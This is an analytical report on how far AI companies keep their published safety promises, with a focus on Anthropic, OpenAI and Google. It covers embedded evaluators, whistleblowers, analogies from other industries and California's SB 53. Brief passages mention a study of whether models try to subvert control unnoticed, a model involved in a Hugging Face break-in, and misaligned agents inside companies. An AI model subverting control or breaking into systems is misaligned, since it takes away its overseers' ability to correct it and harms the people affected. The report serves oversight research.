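None of these studies measures how often companies keep specific, dated promises on time across all their releases. Suppose a company promises to publish a system card on the day of every release and makes 20 releases. It publishes 17 cards on the day, publishes two three weeks late, and never publishes the last one. The company was on time in 85% of cases and eventually published a card in 95%. It would probably get full marks in an index that covers only its flagship model, while someone who had read only about the three failures would think it much less reliable than it is.

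The six 2025 releases compared earlier cannot show how often companies keep their promises, because complaints drew attention to most of them. The Free Systems index cannot show this either, because it lists only models with a card.

Promises about testing are harder to count because the results would need a category for "unknown". Suppose a company promised to test 20 models before release. Public evidence shows that it tested 12 in time and did not test two in time, but there is no evidence about the other six. The company kept its promise for between 60% and 90% of the models. Scoring missing proof as zero would give 60%, and readers could easily assume that the company broke its promise for the other 40%.

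To count how often companies keep their promises, researchers would also need deadlines to check against, and few of the promises have one. OpenAI's promise to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier release has a deadline, but researchers would first have to decide which releases were frontier releases, and OpenAI might disagree.

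## How can outsiders find a gap that nobody announces?

Anyone can spot a change to a company's written safety policy by comparing the new text with the old. When a company leaves the text alone but skips a step, outsiders have to rely on release dates, journalists, the company's own admissions, outside reviewers and employees who speak up. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside reviewers would work inside their offices, and one group soon reported that Anthropic had been more confident in public than in private about how far AI had sped up its research. But the companies control much of what these reviewers can see and publish, and nobody has asked the reviewers for a general check of whether a company follows its safety framework.

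### Dates, documents and reporters' questions

The easiest method is to compare a model's release date with the date of its safety report. This requires saved copies, because companies overwrite their documents. For this reason, it is still uncertain exactly when Google's longer card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's card for Grok 4 went online. Saving a company's safety pages on release day and every week afterwards would avoid most of this uncertainty.

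This method works only for promises to publish something. It could not have revealed the problem with OpenAI's o1 system card, which came out on time.

Reporters can learn more by asking companies directly. When TIME asked, Google admitted that it had given UK AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. Reporters also hear from people who were there, such as the eight sources who told the Financial Times about shortened testing. But people mostly talk when something has upset them, so readers learn little about launches that went well, or about those where everyone involved was content to cut corners.

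### What Anthropic has admitted

In October 2024, Anthropic announced a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reported on its first review of its own compliance. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests. In other tests, it had not used standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk. It promised to track its compliance better and made the policy more flexible. The added flexibility is a formal revision, and it partly solves the problem by making the same conduct less likely to count as a lapse.

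Anthropic made a more serious admission in August 2026, in a 186-page report on the risks of its models between February and July. According to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. The gap concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of that risk, though to no higher than "low".

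We would need to know what the policy required of those filters at the time to call this nonperformance. But it is stronger evidence about self-reporting than the three-day delay, because Anthropic already reviewed its own compliance and published risk reports, and still took most of a year to find the problem. Companies that look less carefully have probably had such gaps too.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had volunteered so much information, some of it alarming, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that presumption, because a company decides which lapses to publish and how to describe them. It also cannot report lapses it has missed.

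A company that has published no lapses may have had none, may not have looked, or may have kept quiet. Two companies might each have ten lapses in a year. If one finds six and publishes five, while the other finds two and publishes none, the second will appear to have the better record. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, has the same bias. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it includes five reviews of companies' risk reports, and all five reports are Anthropic's, so a tally of the faults identified in those reviews would count only against Anthropic, which agreed to be reviewed.

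### METR's access to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees could use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication.

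Anthropic said it could not publish all the evidence about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

METR had recently reviewed another part of the August risk report on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But the public cannot tell from published reviews how a company uses a veto, because a vetoed review would not be published.

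METR's first big project under the closer arrangement measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

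### What the August report left out

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain internal version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

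The exact number matters because of a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model reaches it when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- AI's contribution could plausibly explain the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other resources.

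METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR did not find that Anthropic had definitely exceeded a factor of two. It estimated that in October models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. That estimate does not establish what was true in July. The two versions of the August report differ regardless of the estimate, because Anthropic knew in August that it might have exceeded a factor of two and told the public that it had not.

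This gap between a published report and internal evidence is not necessarily a failure to carry out the policy. The word "expects" raises a harder question for Anthropic, because a company whose central estimate is just under two, and whose models are improving quickly, might well expect to pass two soon. If Anthropic did expect that in August, the threshold arguably applied then, whatever the current figure was.

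Anthropic's position changed quickly after that. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, notes that in the first week of November the company wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic thus accepted the critics' conclusion about the threshold without conceding that the August wording was misleading.

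Outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, particularly given the finding that AI research is already moving very fast. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

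METR had corrected another report before the August one. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the same part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that the evidence, mainly a survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support the conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the review in May and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. An outside reader could have criticised the small survey, but could not have asked for the missing passages.

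### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" too. OpenAI announced the first arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study how AI models behave or work internally.

OpenAI gives the assessors some freedom within boundaries it sets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results). METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. It may well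 make the models safer, but it is not designed to tell the public whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

Apollo and Transluce have published more about their conditions. The table compares these with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks for the acceleration study | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
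| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the reviewer can say about limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions and refused confirmations affected its conclusions | Which access it requested and what OpenAI refused |

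OpenAI can also request a delay in publication. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will see the report before its release. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. In September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It called for access equivalent to an employee's, but in November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it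 accepted "scoped rules of access" for its team of six, with the right to explain its limits publicly.

Critics told NPR that this was far from what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

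Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, so Altman's promise remains unmet in at least that case. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the promise, because this is only a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true, but he noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and he reads the silence as a sign that the company is retreating from it. If he is right, Altman's promise is another commitment that OpenAI has neither withdrawn nor carried out.

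### Employees who speak up

Employees can see things that no reviewer has asked about, and they don't need the company to agree on a scope first. OpenAI has a policy that prohibits retaliation, an anonymous reporting line introduced in April 2024, and an explicit right for staff to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, compared companies' published policies and called OpenAI's the most comprehensive. It also noted that Anthropic had published a policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

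These channels are better for fixing problems than for informing the public. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle the reports, so an employee could report a skipped test and the company could then run it without outsiders learning of the lapse or the fix.

Speaking more openly is risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. They say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The dispute is unresolved, and both accounts could be partly true, because showing outsiders evidence of a safety problem may require sharing confidential information.

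*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers warned in the letter that their dismissals could have a "chilling" effect on other staff. That could happen even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, since colleagues will not know exactly what is allowed.

It could also weaken the outside reviews. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, but this protection helps only if an employee was willing to raise the matter in the first place. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. "Alone" is slightly too strong, since METR can publish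 without a veto at Anthropic, though the redactions show how much control the company keeps.

### Checking compliance regularly

METR's work on the August report touched on compliance because Anthropic's policy happened to include a threshold for what METR was measuring. None of the published assignments at OpenAI includes checking whether the company assigned the risk tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework or met its deadlines.

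*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* proposes that an independent party assess whether a company does what its framework requires. It predicts that such reviews would improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks it describes are expense, security risks, and damage to the company's reputation if the findings are bad. It describes versions from minimal to comprehensive, which differ in who does the review, what they can see, when they do it and how much they publish.

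A reviewer with access to a company's records could settle some arguments quickly. For example, Google's critics have never been able to establish whether it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe risks before 25 March 2025, but a reviewer could probably find out in an afternoon from the dated test records. Regular reviews of every release would also record the promises a company kept, which complaints leave out.

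Gaps would be harder for a reviewer to identify where a policy's wording is unclear. A reviewer of GPT-5.3-Codex would have found no safeguards report on misalignment, and would then have had to decide whether OpenAI's framework required one. A reviewer who has to accept the company's interpretation will miss this kind of gap. It would be better for reviewers to publish their own interpretation beside the company's.

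The expense looks manageable for the companies. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Six studies of that size each year would occupy three to four people full-time, and checking records should usually be easier than measuring the speed of research. Finding enough qualified people who are independent of the companies may be harder.

Security is a more serious objection, because each reviewer with deep access is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and, in a second incident, probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Working on site with company equipment, as at Anthropic, reduces this risk but makes the reviewer more dependent on the company under review.

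The closest thing so far to a regular check across several companies is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents inside the companies, but not general compliance with their frameworks. Companies could leave the pilot without public notice, and METR needed their approval for what it disclosed about them.

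Those terms probably made it easier to get four rivals to take part, but they would be a poor basis for compliance reviews, because a company with something to hide could leave. A company could avoid suspicion that it would do this by announcing in advance who will review it and when the results are due. If it then cancelled the review, outsiders would at least notice that the report was missing.

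## Why leave the policy unchanged instead of revising it?

A company that no longer wants to follow part of its safety policy can usually publish a weaker version, as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind have done. It might instead skip a required step and leave the text unchanged because it wants to avoid a visible retreat or is hurrying to match a rival. It might also think that vague wording never required the step, sincerely disagree about which models the promise covers, or have lost track of the promise. Public evidence doesn't show which of these explains any of the AI cases. Studies of other industries suggest that unfulfilled promises are more common where leaders face little control and outsiders rarely check.

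### Avoiding a visible retreat

Revising a policy can draw criticism because anyone can compare the new version with the old one. In April 2025, OpenAI removed its promise to test fine-tuned models, and Steven Adler accused the company the same day of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to the newsletter Obsolete. If a company skips the tests but leaves the promise in its policy, critics have no change in the text to point to.

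A company that leaves its policy unchanged also keeps its score in any ranking that grades the policy's text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. However, a detailed promise can expose a company to legal liability, which is a reason to delete it.

A company can stop mentioning a climate target and attract little attention. *Limited accountability and awareness* (Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the media covered only three of the failures. Lu found no significant market reaction to a missed target. Another 320 companies' targets "disappeared", meaning the researchers could find no information about the outcome, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability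 of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*. One was Finnair's. In 2020, the airline's financial statements did not mention the old target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some of the 320 may have met their targets without announcing it, though companies normally have good reason to publicize a success.

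To show that an AI company stayed silent on purpose, critics would need evidence of what it knew and why it acted. The best evidence would be a message from before the release in which one employee pointed out the missing step and another argued against amending the policy because of how the change would look. No such message is public in any of the AI cases.

### Competition over release dates

Safety work takes time and money. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as "a cost that rivals can undercut" and argues that when one AI company lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

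Competition can also explain why the policy's text stays the same. A team rushing one launch may intend to follow the policy next time, so nobody thinks of amending it. OpenAI fits this pattern, since it responded to criticism of its one-week test of GPT-4o by saying it would allow more time in future.

If competition is the main cause, lapses should cluster around rivals' launches and be rare at other times. Internal schedules should also show testing time shrinking as the launch date approached. Nobody has made this comparison. Competition is a poor explanation for withholding results that a company already has, because publishing them takes little time. Several companies have also delayed or restricted releases after their own tests, despite competition.

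### Vague wording and sincere disagreement

If a policy doesn't clearly require a step, a company can skip it and see no need to revise the policy. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "requests" tests for a few risks but requires none, and does not guarantee the resources, independence or time to carry them out. An employee could read such a document carefully and still not know whether a one-week test was acceptable.

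Vague wording does not seem to be the main problem, because companies also break clear promises. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework was among the clearest, yet many signatories had still not published one six months after the deadline. Vagueness may also be deliberate, and earlier drafts would show whether someone had replaced a definite requirement with a softer one.

Sincere disagreement over scope is different because someone at the company has decided what the promise covers. The best evidence would be a memo stating the company's reading, written before the disputed release. OpenAI has not published one for its reading of its own framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Further evidence would be that the company keeps to its reading when that is inconvenient. For example, if a company says that only its most capable model needs a full safety report, and it publishes one for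 every such model even when this delays a launch, the reading is probably sincere.

Critics also misread promises. A journalist at Obsolete who follows these companies closely wrote that OpenAI had committed at Seoul to publishing safety results alongside each launch, but the Seoul text contains no such deadline. A product manager could make the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be clearly defined and fit each company's role. This would make lapses easier to recognise and leave companies with fewer honest excuses.

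### Losing track of the promise

The most direct testimony about any of these explanations comes from a former OpenAI employee, who wrote to Obsolete in April 2025 that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed". The employee wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and also could not tell whether OpenAI had kept those promises or who was working on them.

This testimony comes from one unnamed person, and Obsolete gives neither the person's job nor dates of employment. Someone else at OpenAI may have had a complete list, but it would be little use if the people doing the work never saw it. The testimony also fits what is known about turnover at the company. When the people who wrote a promise leave, their successors may not know that it exists. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 and moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in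 July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role around March 2025. OpenAI announced neither change publicly. It also disbanded two other teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI in 2024.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had since brought "all governance" under its Safety Advisory Group, while several teams shared the preparedness work. This could work well if the group tracks the company's public pledges as well as its own framework. The spokesperson also said OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous".

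A case at another company, Anthropic, gives this explanation some independent support. The company took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters for dangerous requests, although it already reviewed its own compliance.

A company that tracks its promises poorly should miss easy ones as well as demanding ones. It will sometimes miss a form that would have taken an hour, or fail to take credit for work it has done. If a company keeps all its easy promises and misses only those that would delay a launch, forgetfulness is a poor explanation. The most useful document would be an internal register that gives each promise an owner and a due date. If the register listed a step as overdue before the release, the company could not say that it had lost track.

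Some lapses are hard to blame on forgetfulness because the affected team's leaders must have noticed them. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, never received the computing power it had been promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete.

### Who carries out a share buyback?

Researchers have studied decoupling, the lasting gap between policy and practice, with much better data in other industries. In the late 1980s, for example, investors pressed large American companies to show that their managers served shareholders. Many responded by announcing share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors, but some then bought few or none.

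*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it each year.

Companies carried out less of their buyback plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by how long the chief executive had served relative to the directors, what share of the directors had been appointed after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also did less when they shared directors with companies that had not carried out their own buybacks, or when they had earlier adopted share-based pay plans for executives and granted few of the shares.

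These effects are statistically reliable but not large. A typical difference in the chief executive's power (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percentage points in the share of the plan carried out each year. Other companies had a stronger influence. The expected share was about two percentage points lower if connected companies had bought none of the shares they announced than if they had bought all of them.

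Companies have benefited from saying nothing about plans they did not carry out. Westphal and Zajac found that investors reacted favourably to announced plans even when companies did not follow through. They also found no sign that the stock market became more sceptical as evidence of unfulfilled buybacks accumulated.

AI companies can benefit in a similar way, because a safety pledge brings most of its good publicity on the day they announce it. Like the buyback plans, most of their promises also have no deadline. If the pattern carries over, a company that has left one safety promise undone is more likely to leave others undone, and companies whose boards have little control over the chief executive should leave more promises undone.

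But a buyback plan allows a company to buy shares without promising to do so by a certain date, so many of the buybacks that never happened would not count as nonperformance. Chief executives also had a direct reason to avoid buybacks, which was to keep the cash under their control, whereas skipping a safety test helps an AI executive mainly by allowing an earlier launch. And Westphal and Zajac could count the shares each company bought, while outsiders usually can't count safety tests.

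### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme for American chemical companies, is closer to the AI pledges. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a deadly accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short.

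King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

The study found no evidence that membership in the programme helped. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the researchers were cautious about concluding that the programme had made members worse. Members tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business when the programme began. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study period,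 so many companies were improving, whether or not they were members.

King and Lenox suggest that some companies used membership as cover. This is plausible, but they measured emissions, not whether members followed the codes. The codes listed what companies should manage but set no pollution targets. A member could have followed every code and still improved slowly, in which case the problem was the policy itself.

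King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, where inspectors from the industry's own institute could turn to the government regulator. The institute twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and one of the resulting inspections ended with an order to shut down. They conclude that voluntary programmes may need penalties from "informed outsiders". Reviewers such as METR are starting to become informed outsiders in AI, but they cannot penalise the companies they review.

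AI companies also share a reputation, much as chemical companies did after Bhopal, so a careless company can benefit from its rivals' good behaviour. But chemical companies had to report their emissions to the government every year, and King and Lenox could not have done their study without those reports. Nobody collects similar figures on AI companies' safety tests.

### When do companies follow through?

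Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that whether facilities keep voluntary promises depends on the circumstances, although the buyback and chemical studies might suggest that such promises are mostly for show. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

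Close monitoring seems to help companies keep their promises, but a promise made under threat may be less sincere. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about competitors may be the most useful one for AI companies. A company that expects its rivals to be checked as well has less reason to fear losing time by testing properly. The other findings are harder to apply because inspectors already had legal powers over the facilities Short and Toffel studied, while no comparable inspectors were visiting AI companies when they made their first safety pledges. Most of these companies are also too new to have the long compliance records that helped predict how the facilities would behave.

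### An illustration of the costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how better monitoring could change a company's choice. Suppose a company loses 15 by complying with a promise before a release, and 10 by openly revising the promise and facing criticism. If it does neither and stays silent, it loses nothing unless someone discovers the lapse, in which case it loses 40 in fines, customers and trust. The expected loss from silence is the chance of discovery times 40.

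| Chance of discovery | Comply | Revise openly | Stay silent | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 10 | 8 | Stay silent |
| 30% | 15 | 10 | 12 | Revise openly |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 20 | Revise openly |

The company switches from staying silent to openly revising its policy when the chance of discovery passes 25%. It never switches to complying, however likely discovery becomes, because revising the promise always costs less. Better detection alone can therefore lead to weaker written policies and no extra testing, though the public would at least know what the company no longer promised.

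For comparison, the media covered three of the 88 missed climate targets, or about 3%. At that rate, the penalty for silence would be little more than 1. Media coverage is probably much more likely for a missing AI safety report, which anyone can notice, than for a skipped test.

Vague wording makes silence less risky for the company. If it can plausibly argue that the promise never covered the model, the damage from discovery might be 20 instead of 40. At a 30% chance of discovery, the expected damage from silence is then 6, which is again the lowest of the choices. A company that expects more scrutiny may therefore prefer a vague promise to an openly weaker one.

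Repeated lapses increase the expected loss from staying silent. Over three releases with a 20% chance of discovery each time, that loss is 24, while the loss from a single revision is still 10. A company that reasons this way should stay silent about an occasional lapse but revise a promise it plans to keep breaking. If it leaves a promise unrevised and unkept for years, it may have lost track of the promise or think discovery is very unlikely.

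*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) reaches a related conclusion with a more detailed model. In the model, a company may know how well it has done on two environmental activities and decides what to disclose. Activists may penalise it if it reports good news and hides bad news. More pressure from activists reduces this selective reporting but also makes some companies disclose less. Companies with good expected performance may stop disclosing altogether, because publicising a success invites scrutiny. The AI equivalent would be a company with a fairly good safety record that publishes fewer test results to avoid arguments about the ones it left out.

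OpenAI removed its promise about fine-tuned models four days after the Financial Times reported on the missing tests. That timing seems to fit the cost model, but the company had been preparing the new version of its framework before the article appeared. Candela, who had worked closely on it according to OpenAI, had moved to another job about three weeks before it came out. Dated drafts would show whether OpenAI removed the promise because it expected someone to notice the missing tests.

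Discovery can also lead to stronger rules. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the chemical industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing out that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal government report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. The cost model leaves out this possibility because it treats the cost of each choice as fixed, but public criticism can make a weaker policy harder to defend.

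If open revision cost 20 instead of 10, compliance would become the cheapest choice once the chance of discovery passed 37.5%. But the higher cost of revision would make it harder for companies to correct bad rules and could discourage them from making promises. Making compliance cheaper avoids both problems. If automated tests and earlier preparation cut its cost from 15 to 9, compliance would be the cheapest choice once the chance of discovery passed 22.5%, even with revision still at 10.

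## Can the law make companies follow their published policies?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and a court can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the law binds a company only to the document it publishes to comply with SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for that purpose and kept their better-known policies. The law also sets a firm deadline for safety reports, but it does not regulate how long companies test or which version they test. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

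### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each of these companies must:

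- Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and risks from the company's own use of its models.
- Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.
- Publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.
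- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control.

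The law's deadline for reports fills the largest gap in the White House and Seoul pledges. The law also defines deployment, which the pledges don't. A company deploys a model by making it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have struggled to claim this exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since hundreds of millions of people could use the model.

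Whether GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", as OpenAI claimed, would now depend on how much computing power went into it, regardless of its scores. This rule is clearer, but outsiders usually can't check the figure. A company that trains its models efficiently could also release one of the best in the world without having to report on it.

The 30-day rule for changes may let a company stop following its published policy before it tells the public. Suppose a company drops a required test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without the test on 10 March, and publishes the new text with a justification on 30 March. It has arguably complied with the law, although the public could read only the old policy for most of March. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a weak one may be enough.

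SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so it would be of limited use to employees like the three OpenAI fired in the autumn, who say the company punished them partly for working with outsiders.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on how severe the violation is. The law does not define what counts as one violation. A company that releases three models without reports has probably committed three, for a maximum of $3 million, but the attorney general might try to count each missing assessment separately. Even for the smallest company with these duties, the $1 million maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the earlier cost model, a fine of this size would do little to discourage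 silence, so most of the deterrent would have to come from publicity and lost customers.

### Is the Preparedness Framework legally binding?

Fortune has described OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as both legally binding and voluntary. In February 2026, during the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan wrote that OpenAI's safety commitments were "now legally binding under California law". By July, Fortune was calling the framework voluntary. Each description was probably about right when Fortune published it, because OpenAI changed which document it used to comply with the law.

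SB 53 required a published framework from 1 January, but OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. In February, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for meeting this requirement, since it fits the law's definition of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also defended itself by disputing what the Preparedness Framework meant, when it could have ended the argument by pointing to a different document. If OpenAI had published another document to comply with SB 53, the Preparedness Framework may never have been binding.

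In the newer document, OpenAI states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Since May, breaking the Preparedness Framework, including its halt clause for Critical models, has therefore not in itself violated SB 53.

The ban on misleading statements covers everything a company tells the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to be following its Preparedness Framework while knowingly skipping part of it, the claim could be illegal even though the framework is voluntary.

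OpenAI may have needed to justify the May switch itself. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legal framework until then, replacing it with a document that has no halt clause looks like a material change. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new document applied relevant parts of its approach to "specific regulatory obligations", but did not present it as a replacement for an earlier legal framework.

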